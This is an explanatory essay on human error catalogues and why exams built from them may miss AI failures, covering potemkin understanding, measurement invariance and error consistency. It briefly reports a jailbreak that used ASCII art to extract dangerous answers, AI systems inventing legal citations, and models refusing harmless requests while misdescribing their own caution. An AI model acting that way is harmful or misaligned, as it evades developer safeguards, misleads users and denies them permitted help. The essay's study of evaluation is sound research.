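# Why tests built from catalogues of human error miss the failures of AI systems

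## Catalogues of human error and how tests are built from them

A human error taxonomy is an ordered catalogue of the mistakes people make, usually sorted by cause. Linguists were collecting slips of the tongue by the 1890s, and psychologists, engineers and accident investigators later compiled catalogues for cockpits, control rooms and hospitals. An examiner who knows which mistakes pilots make can write a test that gives candidates the chance to make them, and can stop those who fail from flying. A human-derived test consists of items chosen to expose mistakes people make, either directly from a catalogue or by way of an existing exam.

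Developers and researchers now give such tests to AI systems. Many of these systems, including most current AI assistants, run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools or acting on its surroundings, for example by running programs or placing orders. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare AI systems.

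### Error, fault, failure and failure mode

Psychologists and engineers use the word "error" differently. Psychologists usually mean an unintended departure from what a person meant to do or achieve, although Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* that no universal definition exists. Engineers need a word for each stage between a person's mistake and a system failure. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, takes these words from an international standard vocabulary for software engineering. An error is a human action or system state that produces an incorrect result. A fault is the manifestation of an error in the software. Encountering a fault can cause a failure, which occurs when the system can no longer perform a required function or cannot perform it within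 specified limits.

Suppose a programmer writing software for a hospital infusion pump forgets to convert pounds to kilograms. The forgetting is the error, and the wrong line of code is the fault, which may have no effect for months. The failure occurs when a nurse enters a patient's weight in pounds and the pump delivers more than twice the proper dose. A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system fails, rather than a single failure. This pump's failure mode is overdosing whenever the weight is entered in pounds.

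### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, the psychologist Donald Norman (1981) defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend to perform. He examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and sorted them using a theory of how people carry out skilled actions. In this theory, an intention activates a set of schemas, units of memory that each direct part of an action. Each activated schema takes effect when conditions match its trigger. A driver going home does not plan every turn, because the schemas for braking, steering and following the route run largely by themselves.

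Slips can arise at three points. First, a person may misread the situation while forming an intention, as when someone using a text editor tries to type a word into the document while the program is in command mode. Second, schemas may be activated incorrectly. In Norman's example, a driver means to stop at the fish store, just off the usual route home. If the schema for the detour is not active enough at the critical junction, the driver follows the familiar route and arrives home without fish, which Norman called a capture error. Third, a schema may be triggered at the wrong moment or out of order, as when a speaker says "sweeter hitch" for "heater switch".

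Norman left out bad decisions, since a person who carries out a poor plan perfectly has not slipped. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who studied the operators of industrial plants, included them in a scheme with three levels of performance. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and runs without conscious control. At the rule-based level, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored procedure. Knowledge-based behaviour begins where no procedure fits, so the person has to set an explicit goal and use an understanding of how the system works to reason towards a plan. In lecture notes on the scheme, Johnson lists typical errors for each level: ordinary variability of performance at the skill level, misclassified situations and wrongly recalled rules at the rule level, and incomplete knowledge at the knowledge level. Moving from one level to another is also difficult. After the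 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators told Congress that they had kept looking for the right procedure during an event for which nobody had written one.

The British psychologist James Reason combined these ideas into what is now the most familiar vocabulary. He classified errors by asking whether the person intended to act, if so whether the actions went as planned, and if they did, whether they achieved the desired outcome. If the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. According to *What do family physicians consider an error?*, Reason tied slips to observable actions and failures of attention, and lapses to more internal failures of memory. If the actions went as planned but did not achieve the desired outcome, the error is a mistake, which means the plan itself was wrong.

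HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, distinguishes violations, which are deliberate deviations from a rule or procedure, from errors, which are actions or decisions the person did not intend. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants* examined 55 chemical accidents in South Korea between 2010 and 2017 and, following HSE's guideline, attributed 41 of them to human failure.

The labels have changed meaning between fields. An influential American report on medical safety used "error" for failures of both execution and planning, whereas Reason had at first used the word only for failures of execution. Xiao and colleagues group lapses with mistakes as failures of planning, which does not fit Reason's account of a lapse as forgetting something partway through a task. Test writers have to decide which definitions to use, because a task that strains memory looks quite different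 from one that invites a bad plan.

### HFACS and the causes behind the act

Aviation safety researchers wanted a scheme that also covered what lay behind the pilot's act. Reason's "Swiss cheese" model described an organisation's defences as layers with holes, and an accident as what happens when the holes line up. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, objected that the theory never specified what the holes were in everyday operations. They developed HFACS from more than 300 naval aviation accidents and refined it with data from other military and civilian bodies. The 2000 version had 17 causal categories. The version in Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues (2006), *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents*, had 19 on four levels, because categories for the physical and technological environment had been added.

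| Level | Causal categories |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based errors; decision errors; perceptual errors; routine violations; exceptional violations |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Adverse mental states; adverse physiological states; physical or mental limitations; crew resource management; personal readiness; physical environment; technological environment |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision; planned inappropriate operations; failure to correct a known problem; supervisory violations |
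| Organizational influences | Resource management; organizational climate; operational process |

One accident can fall under several categories. In 1972 an airliner crashed at night in the Florida Everglades while its crew was busy with a burnt-out indicator light. The altitude hold had disconnected and nobody was watching the altitude. Fixating on a minor fault is a typical skill-based error, while failing to divide the work between troubleshooting and flying falls under crew resource management. Identifying causes at the higher levels takes more conjecture. In the 1982 crash into the Potomac River in Washington, the captain repeatedly dismissed his first officer's warnings about the engine instruments. Shappell and Wiegmann suggest that whoever paired a dominant captain with a junior colleague may share the blame, though they acknowledge that the official report did not specifically address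 the pairing.

HFACS also divides violations into routine and exceptional ones. A driver who always goes five to ten miles an hour over the limit, on roads where the police tolerate it, commits a routine violation. Someone who once drives at 105 in a 55 zone commits an exceptional one. It is exceptional because it is out of character and no authority condones it, not because the speed is extreme.

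### What the catalogues assume about the person

All of these schemes describe a person with limited attention. Practice makes an action automatic, which frees attention for other things but makes the action more prone to error when something unusual comes up. The schemes also assume that people forget things, especially under stress or after an interruption, as when pilots forget to set the flaps or lower the landing gear. Habit explains the capture errors. William James noted in 1890 that very absent-minded people who went upstairs to dress for dinner sometimes undressed and got into bed.

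The catalogues also include bodily causes of error. HFACS covers fatigue, disturbed sleep rhythms, illness, alcohol, lack of oxygen and the illusions that arise when a pilot loses sight of the horizon. Shappell and colleagues count running ten miles before a flight as a possible failure of personal readiness, although no regulation forbids it.

Finally, an investigator has to compare the act with what the person intended, because one visible event can belong in several categories. Norman analysed slips from his own collection only if the person or an observer had recorded them immediately, and he tried to find out what the person had been thinking at the time. When a pilot lands with the wheels up, for example, the damage to the aircraft does not show why. The pilot may have forgotten to lower them (a lapse), moved the flap lever instead of the landing-gear lever (a slip), or decided after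 misdiagnosing an emergency that a wheels-up landing was safest (a mistake). If the pilot had deliberately skipped the checklist, the investigator would record a violation.

### From catalogue to test

Getting from a catalogue of errors to a certificate takes five steps. The first is to collect mistakes from accident reports, diaries or observation. The method of collection determines which mistakes are included. For example, a file of naval accidents contains few errors that a crew caught in time.

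The collector then groups the mistakes by cause rather than by outward form. Sorting by form might separate omissions, where a person leaves out a required action, from commissions, where a person does something wrong or unnecessary. Norman complained that such lists quickly become unwieldy and reveal little about the mechanism behind the mistakes. Grouping by cause also saves the examiner work, because one exercise can test for different mistakes that share a cause. For example, forgetting the flaps and forgetting the landing gear can both result from an interrupted checklist.

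Next, the examiner writes items that set up the cause of each error. To probe for lapses, a flight instructor might interrupt a checklist halfway through with a radio call and watch where the pilot resumes. To test for capture errors, the instructor could change one step in a routine the candidate knows by heart. For rule-based mistakes, the instructor might present instrument readings that resemble a common emergency but call for another procedure. Multiple-choice questions in a written exam can also probe for errors, since each wrong option can match a particular misunderstanding. Ideally, the items would form a keystone set, a minimal set of questions such that only a person who understands the concept can answer them all correctly.

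The examiners then set a pass mark, commonly by judging what a barely competent practitioner would score. Few exams require a perfect score, so in setting the mark the examiners also decide how many errors of each kind to tolerate. The last step is to certify, which means treating a pass as enough reason to trust or deploy the person or system that took the test.

### Open and inherited catalogues

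Some tests are openly based on a catalogue of human error, and a reader can trace each item or scored error to one of its published categories. Other tests rely on a catalogue without naming it. Bar exam writers know from experience which rules students confuse. A driving test reflects categories of driver error, and a checklist records the steps that people tend to leave out. A researcher who gives such an exam to an LLM adopts its writers' choices about which errors to test for, even if nobody involved has read Reason's or Norman's work on human error.

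The inherited route, reusing an existing exam, is more common in AI than building a test openly on a taxonomy. An exam already has questions, an answer key and often a record of how people scored, whereas a taxonomy-based test requires experts to read answers line by line and agree on what went wrong.

*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) takes its 175 multiple-choice questions from a study guide to American civil procedure for law students. It adds a two-level error taxonomy "designed to mirror" the errors people make in understanding a passage and building an argument. The first level covers the steps of an argument and draws on the lawyers' distinction between errors of law and errors of fact. Its categories are misinterpretation of the rules or the situation, irrelevant premises, and "factual hallucination",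 where the model contradicts the facts of the case or invents new ones. The second level covers the conclusion and records whether the answer was right and whether the premises supported it.

The taxonomy is human in design, but Mishra and colleagues fitted it to machine output. Four LLMs answered the same 30 questions, producing 120 chains of reasoning with about 537 steps in all. Human reviewers read the chains and revised the categories until no new errors turned up. One resulting category covers a model that picks the correct option letter but misstates the option's content, which is not a typical student error.

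One question concerns Marla, who has gone to Denver for a two-year course and may or may not stay. Her legal domicile is Colorado, since she lives there and has no definite plan to leave, but many LLMs chose Montana because the course is short. In one chain of reasoning, the model chose Colorado but described her intent as ambiguous along the way. The study counted this as a right conclusion from a false premise, though the response would have received full marks if graded only against an answer key.

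The models often chose the right option but made errors in their reasoning. Mishra and colleagues scored a chain of reasoning as correct only if every premise and the conclusion were free of error. GPT-4o, the best of the five models and now an old one, chose the right option on 73.7% of the questions but produced a flawless chain on only 44.5%. The average gap across the five models was about 27 percentage points.

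That figure is probably too high. It comes from an automatic evaluator running on GPT-4o, used because reading every chain by hand would have taken too long. Human reviewers, working on the 30-question subset with four of the models, found an average drop of only about 12 points. Of the steps the human reviewers judged sound, the evaluator marked between 86% and 94% as sound, depending on the model. If its false alarms were independent, it would wrongly find an error in between a fifth and a half of all flawless chains of four or five steps. It was also poor at identifying the kind of error, and often confused misinterpretation with irrelevance or hallucination.

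Mishra and colleagues also gave models the taxonomy's error definitions along with the question, to see whether this would reduce their errors. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, improved by up to four percentage points. Gemini-1.5-Flash improved under two of the four prompting methods and got slightly worse under the other two.

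## Why a pass means something for a person and may not for a machine

A bar exam has a few hundred questions, but a lawyer will meet thousands of situations that none of them covered. Examiners still trust the result because people's mistakes fall into groups with a shared cause. A student who has confused two rules of procedure will get most questions about those rules wrong, so a few questions are enough to reveal the confusion. An examiner who certifies a machine on the same exam assumes that its mistakes are grouped in the same way.

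### The keystone argument

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turned this assumption into a formal condition. They define a concept as a set of rules that sorts things into instances and non-instances. "Haiku" is a concept, but Abraham Lincoln's year of birth is not, because it is a single fact. X is the set of all strings relevant to the concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that labels each string in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and exactly one interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can hold, and every member other than f\* is a way a person might misunderstand the concept. F_l is the corresponding set for LLMs.

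In this notation, a keystone set is a minimal set S of strings such that any f in F_h that agrees with f\* on every string in S is equal to f\*.

The haiku example shows how small S can be. Mancoridis and colleagues define a haiku as a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables, and imagine a person who believes the pattern is 5-8-5. All of that person's haikus will be wrong in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that people make only two other mistakes, which are accepting any three-line poem and accepting a 5-7-5 poem only if it is about nature. Two test items are then enough to catch all three mistakes, a 5-7-5 poem about an office printer and a 5-8-5 poem about autumn rain.

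| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem about a printer | 5-8-5 poem about rain | The printer poem in capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (f\*) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Person: the pattern is 5-8-5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person: any three lines will do | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person: it must be about nature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine: rejects capitals | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each human misreading differs from f\* on the printer poem, the rain poem or both, so a person who judges both correctly has understood what a haiku is. The examiner needs both poems because a person with the nature misreading would pass without the printer poem, and so would a person who accepts any three lines if the rain poem were missing.

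The bottom row shows an invented machine misreading that matches f\* except on poems in capital letters. A machine with this misreading judges both test poems correctly but rejects the printer poem in capitals. That poem is then a potemkin, Mancoridis and colleagues' term for a string that a system gets wrong despite answering the whole keystone set correctly. The name refers to the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only façades.

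Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone sets are a valid test of LLMs if F_l = F_h. This condition is sufficient but stronger than necessary, because the test works as long as no wrong interpretation in F_l agrees with f\* on all of S. For example, a machine that took every English sentence for a haiku would hold an interpretation outside F_h, but it would still fail the test because it would call the rain poem a haiku.

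An examiner who knew about the capitals misreading could add a poem in capitals. The same approach works for any misreading the examiner knows of, and the test stays short while there are few of them. A minimal set never has more items than there are misreadings to exclude, because each item must catch at least one that the others miss. The test gets longer as the variety of F_l increases. In the extreme case, where for every string there is a possible machine that errs on that string alone, the only adequate test is the whole of X.

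### Errors outside the test

The keystone argument treats understanding as all or nothing. A developer more often wants to know how frequently a system will still fail after testing and repair. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a system errs on 5% of uses and the developer repairs every failure the test covers. The system's error mass is all its errors, weighted by how often they occur in use. The remaining failure rate is 5% multiplied by the share of the error mass that lies outside the test.

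Suppose a system fails on 5% of uses, and its developers repair every failure covered by a test built from human errors. If the system erred as people do, the test might miss only 2% of its failures, and the repaired system would fail on 0.1% of uses, or one in 1,000. If the test missed 40% of them, the repaired system would fail on 2% of uses, or one in 50. Both repaired systems would get a perfect score on the test, although one fails twenty times as often as the other. A longer test would not help if the new items came from the same catalogue of human errors.

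### The potemkin experiments

To find out whether potemkins occur in practice, Mancoridis and colleagues needed a keystone that would work for many concepts. They chose the definition, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku can also use the concept. They asked seven LLMs to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine concepts from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. Each model then had to use the concepts in three kinds of task. In classification, it judged whether an example was a true instance. In generation, it produced an instance under extra constraints, such as an example of a literary technique that involved friendship, used dialogue and included the word "gravity". In editing, it changed a text to make it an instance of the concept or to stop it from being one.

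The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For concepts they had defined correctly, they still misclassified about 28% of the examples and failed 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues report these failures as potemkin rates of 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. They doubled the error rate for classification so that 1 corresponds to chance, because a model that guesses gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce words that rhymed, and then recognised that its words did not rhyme.

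Some of the tasks were difficult for reasons that have little to do with the concept. Two models, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL, failed every generation task in game theory. In one of those tasks, the model had to produce a three-by-three table of payoffs in which no number appeared twice and exactly the specified number of outcomes were Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. Many people who understand Pareto optimality would probably get that wrong at the first attempt. The classification tasks for psychological biases used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged each post and the majority view counted as the right answer, so some of the models' errors may reflect debatable labels.

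A single definition is also a weak keystone, since a student can recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which a model passed only if it also classified several examples correctly. They then checked its answers to ten further questions about using the concept. The longer keystone brought only modest gains.

Their other procedure is automated. A model first answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. If the answer is right, the model writes five more questions that rely on the same concept and answers them. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. The model then grades all these answers in separate queries. Rejecting its own original answer or accepting an altered one counts as a potemkin.

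Across nine models the average rate was 0.62. This figure is doubled too, so the grades went against expectation in about 31% of cases. When a model rejects its own answer, it misunderstood the concept either when answering, if the answer was wrong, or when grading, if the answer was right. In one example, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people, where one's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. It correctly answered that the two were third cousins, but did not accept this answer when grading. Mancoridis and colleagues call the average rate a lower bound because the procedure misses any error that a model makes in an answer and then fails to notice when grading.

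The lower bound holds only if every disagreement reflects a misunderstanding of the concept. The instructions required the model to accept an answer only if its reasoning was also completely correct, so a strict grader could reject a right answer over a detail in the reasoning. A grader can also miss a planted error through something closer to inattention than to misunderstanding, as a human proofreader does.

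In a simpler check, Mancoridis and colleagues asked the nine models for five instances and five non-instances of each concept, and later asked each model whether its own examples were instances. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, and o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, did so in about 1.5%. Yet o3-mini had the higher potemkin rate under the automated procedure, at 0.66 against 0.46 for GPT-4o, so the two measures evidently capture different weaknesses.

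These results all date from 2025, and the models are now old. Nobody appears to have published a rerun on 2026 models, so the potemkin rates of current systems are unknown. Other studies have found related gaps between stating something and applying it. In *SimpleToM* (2024), models were much better at identifying what characters in a story had in mind than at predicting what those characters would do. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small models on a market in which competing sellers choose their locations. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but applied one in only 1 of 135 judgments.

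The newer GPT-5-mini did better. Under one of five conditions, it described a correct strategy in 25.9% of cases and carried one out in the same share. The results still list a gap of 14.8% for that condition, which may be because the model sometimes described the right strategy without following it and just as often followed it without describing it. *InvestPhilBench* (2026), a benchmark on the decision procedures of expert investors, reports that a gap between stating and applying procedures persists in a different form among frontier models.

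### Objections to the argument

Mancoridis and colleagues describe the models' mix of right and wrong answers as "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". They ran no human control group. They support the claim with a qualitative check and an appendix of examples, which they selected because people would not typically make those mistakes. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students can and do memorise definitions to pass exams. Its author guesses that people would have a lower potemkin rate than the models, but there is no control group to confirm this. The post also halves the rates for generation and editing, although they had not been doubled, which makes the models look better than they were.

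People's answers differ from their actions in other ways too. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites research in which people's moral opinions about eating meat correlated only weakly with what they ate. It adds that psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, developed partly to draw valid conclusions from questionnaires despite such differences.

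The keystone argument still holds after these objections, but in a weaker form. An exam for people can be useful despite some gap between knowing and doing, provided the gap is small or the examiners know roughly how large it is, and they have had generations of candidates to learn from. Licensing bodies also rarely rely on definitions alone. A learner driver has to pass a road test, and a new doctor works under supervision. To show that a pass means less for a machine, researchers would have to measure the gap between knowing and doing in people too, and the 2025 experiments measured it only in machines.

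Another objection is that a system may not give each string one fixed verdict. LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can get an item right on one run and wrong on the next. A wrong answer may then be due to chance rather than a stable misunderstanding. This problem particularly affects the generation results, because Mancoridis and colleagues collected one response per model and concept. Each model's overall rate for generation rests on at most 32 responses, with a standard error of eight or nine percentage points. The formal argument can allow for this variation if f(x) is redefined as the probability that the system accepts x. The examiner then has to ask each keystone question many times, since one right answer from an erratic system proves little.

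A pass still predicts how a model will do on similar questions. If a model gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right, it should get about 95% of another sample from the same source right, whether or not it understands the subject. Mancoridis and colleagues accept this, and it would justify using the model to answer more questions of that kind. But the score doesn't show that the model can draft a contract or advise a patient, because those tasks do not come from the pool of exam questions.

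### Measurement invariance

Psychologists met a version of this problem long before LLMs, when they gave a test developed for one population to another. They look for measurement invariance, the property that a test measures the same thing in the same way in two populations. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a definition that the statistician William Meredith published in 1993. Let X be the answers to a test, ξ the trait it should measure and g a group of test takers. The test is invariant with respect to g if, for every level y of the trait,

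F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where F is the probability distribution of the answers. For anyone who already knows a test taker's level of the trait, the group should add no information about the answers.

To check this, researchers often model the answer to each item i as X_i = α_i + λ_i·ξ + ε_i, where α_i is a baseline, ξ is the trait, ε_i is noise, and λ_i, the factor loading, is how strongly the trait affects the answer. They estimate these quantities separately for the two groups and compare them. A weaker form, metric invariance, requires only the loadings to match.

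Sühr and colleagues examine one item from a personality questionnaire, which asks whether the respondent "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, the item loaded 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in the answers (the square of the loading). In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6%, and the item loaded almost as strongly on neuroticism, at 0.24.

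The comparison is imperfect because the human loading describes differences between people, whereas GPT-4's describes variation between runs of one system. One person who filled in the questionnaire 100 times might not reproduce the human pattern either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one LLM as a population is disputable. They also had to exclude 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

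Other studies, however, reach similar conclusions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that models of personality structure derived from people fit LLM answers poorly. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) examined 37 LLMs as simulated survey respondents. On two sets of workplace questions, the median model's answers varied about half as much as people's. Scales that measure distinct things in people also merged into one, so a researcher reading the scores separately would see distinctions that weren't in the answers.

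*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects that invariance is hard to achieve even between human populations, for example across cultures. A failed check therefore doesn't prove that machines work in a fundamentally different way from people, but it does mean that the two groups' scores can't be compared, just as it would if both groups were human.

Psychometricians apply the same idea to single exam questions. Differential item functioning occurs when test takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. To detect it, an analyst can fit a logistic regression:

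log-odds of a correct answer = a + b·ability + c·group

If c is clearly different from zero, the question favours one group over the other at the same level of ability. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025), which ran this check on students, flagged questions with a statistically significant shift of more than 0.6. A shift of 0.6 means that one group has about a 65% chance of answering correctly when the other has a 50% chance.

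Ability is hard to estimate when one group consists of people and the other of LLMs. The analyst has to estimate it from the rest of the exam, so if something unrelated to ability makes every question easier for LLMs, the advantage will appear in the regression as higher ability. Research on using LLMs to estimate how hard questions are for people shows how much the two groups can differ. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), LLMs can rank questions from easy to hard reasonably well and still get the actual difficulties badly wrong. In one case the root-mean-square error was 1.90 on questions whose difficulties ranged only from -2 to 2. If the difficulties were evenly spread, rating every question as average would have given a smaller error, about 1.15. These results don't show whether people and models get the same questions wrong,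 which would require comparing their errors item by item.

### The case for AI-specific tests

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests for AI systems instead. They compare the current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would declare the robot dead if it showed zero. They also warn of false certification, and argue that publicity about LLMs passing the bar exam encourages misplaced trust. They point to three lawyers whom a Wyoming judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up. The incident shows that such trust can be harmful, but not that the exam results caused the lawyers' trust.

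*Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives processing speed as an example of an indicator that works for people but can be useless for machines. Psychologists treat it as a sign of intelligence, but small language models usually run faster than large ones without being more intelligent.

The most direct evidence comes from Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), who compared test scores with behaviour in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*. They gave 17 LLMs established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to black and white users, and give advice on moral dilemmas. Scores on the different questionnaires correlated with one another, as expected from psychological theory. But the scores did not match the models' behaviour, and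 for sexism and racism they correlated negatively with it. A developer who chose a model by its questionnaire scores could therefore have picked one of the more biased ones.

Sühr and colleagues accept that existing benchmarks remain useful for ranking models. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed much the same. This stability depends on the models having the same training data, so it does not extend to comparisons between models and people. Someone deciding whether to deploy a system also needs to know how often it will fail, which a ranking does not show.

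Designing better tests raises problems that human testing does not have. Psychometricians calibrate a test on a representative sample of a population, but it is unclear what a representative sample of LLMs would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them derived from the same few originals, and new models keep changing the population. Researchers disagree on whether one model should count as an individual or as a population. However, they can make a model start every test with no memory of the last one, or change its training data to see how its answers change, neither of which is possible with people.

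Questions written for machines can also produce answers that don't match the machines' behaviour. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about behaviour typical of LLMs, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, and gave them to 25 models 30 times each. The answers were stable and fell into five clear dimensions, which did not match the usual human personality traits. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between these ratings and the models' descriptions of themselves was 0.09.

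The failure was clearest for caution. Human raters and LLM judges largely agreed on which models were cautious, but the models' own answers correlated slightly negatively with the human ratings. Only wordiness showed a moderate correlation, 0.40, and with 25 models the true value could still be zero. Contreras tested only self-description. An AI-specific test in which models perform tasks may do better, but its designers would still have to check the scores against what the models do in use.

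## How far machine errors resemble human errors

The case against human-derived tests depends on how much machine errors differ from human errors. If an AI system failed on the same things as people, a test written for people would catch most of its failures.

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that LLM errors differ greatly from human ones. People have built protections against their own mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make errors when they do the same task for too long, and hospital staff count surgical instruments so that none stays inside the patient. These measures work because human errors are fairly predictable. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, will do worse when tired, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. In their account, LLM errors come at seemingly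 random times and do not cluster around particular topics, so a model might be as likely to fail a calculus question as to propose that cabbages eat goats. They add that LLMs express wrong answers as confidently as correct ones.

The claim about clustering matters most for testing, because if machine errors were spread evenly over everything a system can be asked, no short exam would find them.

Schneier and Sanders concede that some of the seemingly strange errors LLMs make resemble human ones. Small changes in wording can change an LLM's answer, but pollsters know that wording changes people's answers too. Some models guess familiar place names such as "America" when the right answer is more exotic, which may resemble the availability heuristic, people's habit of relying on whatever comes to mind first. Some also retrieve facts from the beginning and end of a long document better than facts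 from the middle, although training on more examples of such retrieval reduces the problem. The tricks that get a model to disobey its developer's instructions often resemble the ones con artists use on people, such as pretending to be someone else, but others would not fool a person. For example, one group got an LLM to answer dangerous questions by posing them in ASCII art, pictures made of typed characters.

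The essay reports no measurements of its own, but other researchers have measured much of what it describes.

### Error consistency

Two systems that are both highly accurate will agree on most items even if they have nothing in common. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance. If the systems have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on this share of the items:

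expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between raters:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means both systems fail on the same items. Suppose a person and a machine are each 90% accurate. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they agree on 85% of the items, kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17.

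At these rates, the person and the machine each make 100 errors on 1,000 items. By chance, 10 of these would fall on the same items, and an observed agreement of 85% means that 25 do. A test of every item this person got wrong would therefore catch 25 of the machine's errors and miss the other 75. This overstates the problem for a real exam, because its writers draw on the mistakes of many people. Two people don't share all their errors either, so the kappa between a machine and a person should be compared with the kappa between people.

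Kappa takes into account only whether each answer was right, so two systems that fail on the same item in completely different ways count as agreeing. It also cannot reach 1 when their accuracies differ. If a person scores 75% and a machine scores 54%, the highest possible kappa is about 0.56.

Geirhos and colleagues used data from an experiment in which ten people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair. The hardest set combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On these pictures, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, did no better at 0.066, and its errors were far closer to ResNet-50's than to any person's. AlexNet, from 2012, scored 0.080, so eight years of progress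 in accuracy had not made the errors on these pictures more human-like. On silhouettes, however, the more accurate networks did make more human-like errors.

Newer vision models make errors that are closer to human errors. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of unusual images for models trained on web-scale data, reports kappas between 0.15 and 0.45. *HumanVQA* (2026) compares 20 models with people on questions about pictures, and the highest kappas between models and people were about 0.4. Comparing one participant with the rest gave 0.37 and 0.39 in the two conditions where people saw the picture only briefly, and 0.63 and 0.51 in two where they had longer. The tasks in these studies differ too much to treat the rise from 0.07 to 0.4 as a trend. Still, the best models now share errors with people about as much as people share them with one another after a brief look, and clearly less than people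 do when they have longer.

People also differ greatly from one another. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and vision models group shapes, found an average kappa of 0.489 between its ten observers, but individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Comparing a model with only one person therefore provides little evidence of how closely the model resembles people in general.

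Some of the remaining difference is hard to see in a model's output. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) sorted models' errors in describing pictures into types, such as failing to detect an object or naming one that isn't there. In recent models, the only type still significant was relying on different regions of the image than people do. Across all the models, this error changed the descriptions least.

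Errors that look random to people need not be random. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six vision-language models three times each on pictures of winding paths, where the answer was a sequence of eight colours. Agreement between runs of the same model, measured by kappa, was between 0.64 and 0.96. When two runs both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model, although a vast number of wrong sequences were possible. Asking again and taking the majority answer is therefore less likely to remove such errors, but testers can find and record them because they repeat.

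### Do machines fail where people find things hard?

*More Accurate, Less Human* shows that kappa for a model compared with a group of people is also a rescaled covariance between the model's correct answers and the share of people who got each item right. It therefore measures whether the model fails on the items people find difficult.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) examined this question for 32 LLMs released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were additions of up to 100 digits, anagrams, geography questions, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. The researchers gave each item a difficulty score from 0 to 100, which estimated how often an average person would fail it, and tried 15 phrasings of each task. They scored responses as correct, wrong or avoided, whereas most benchmarks do not separate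 wrong answers from avoided ones.

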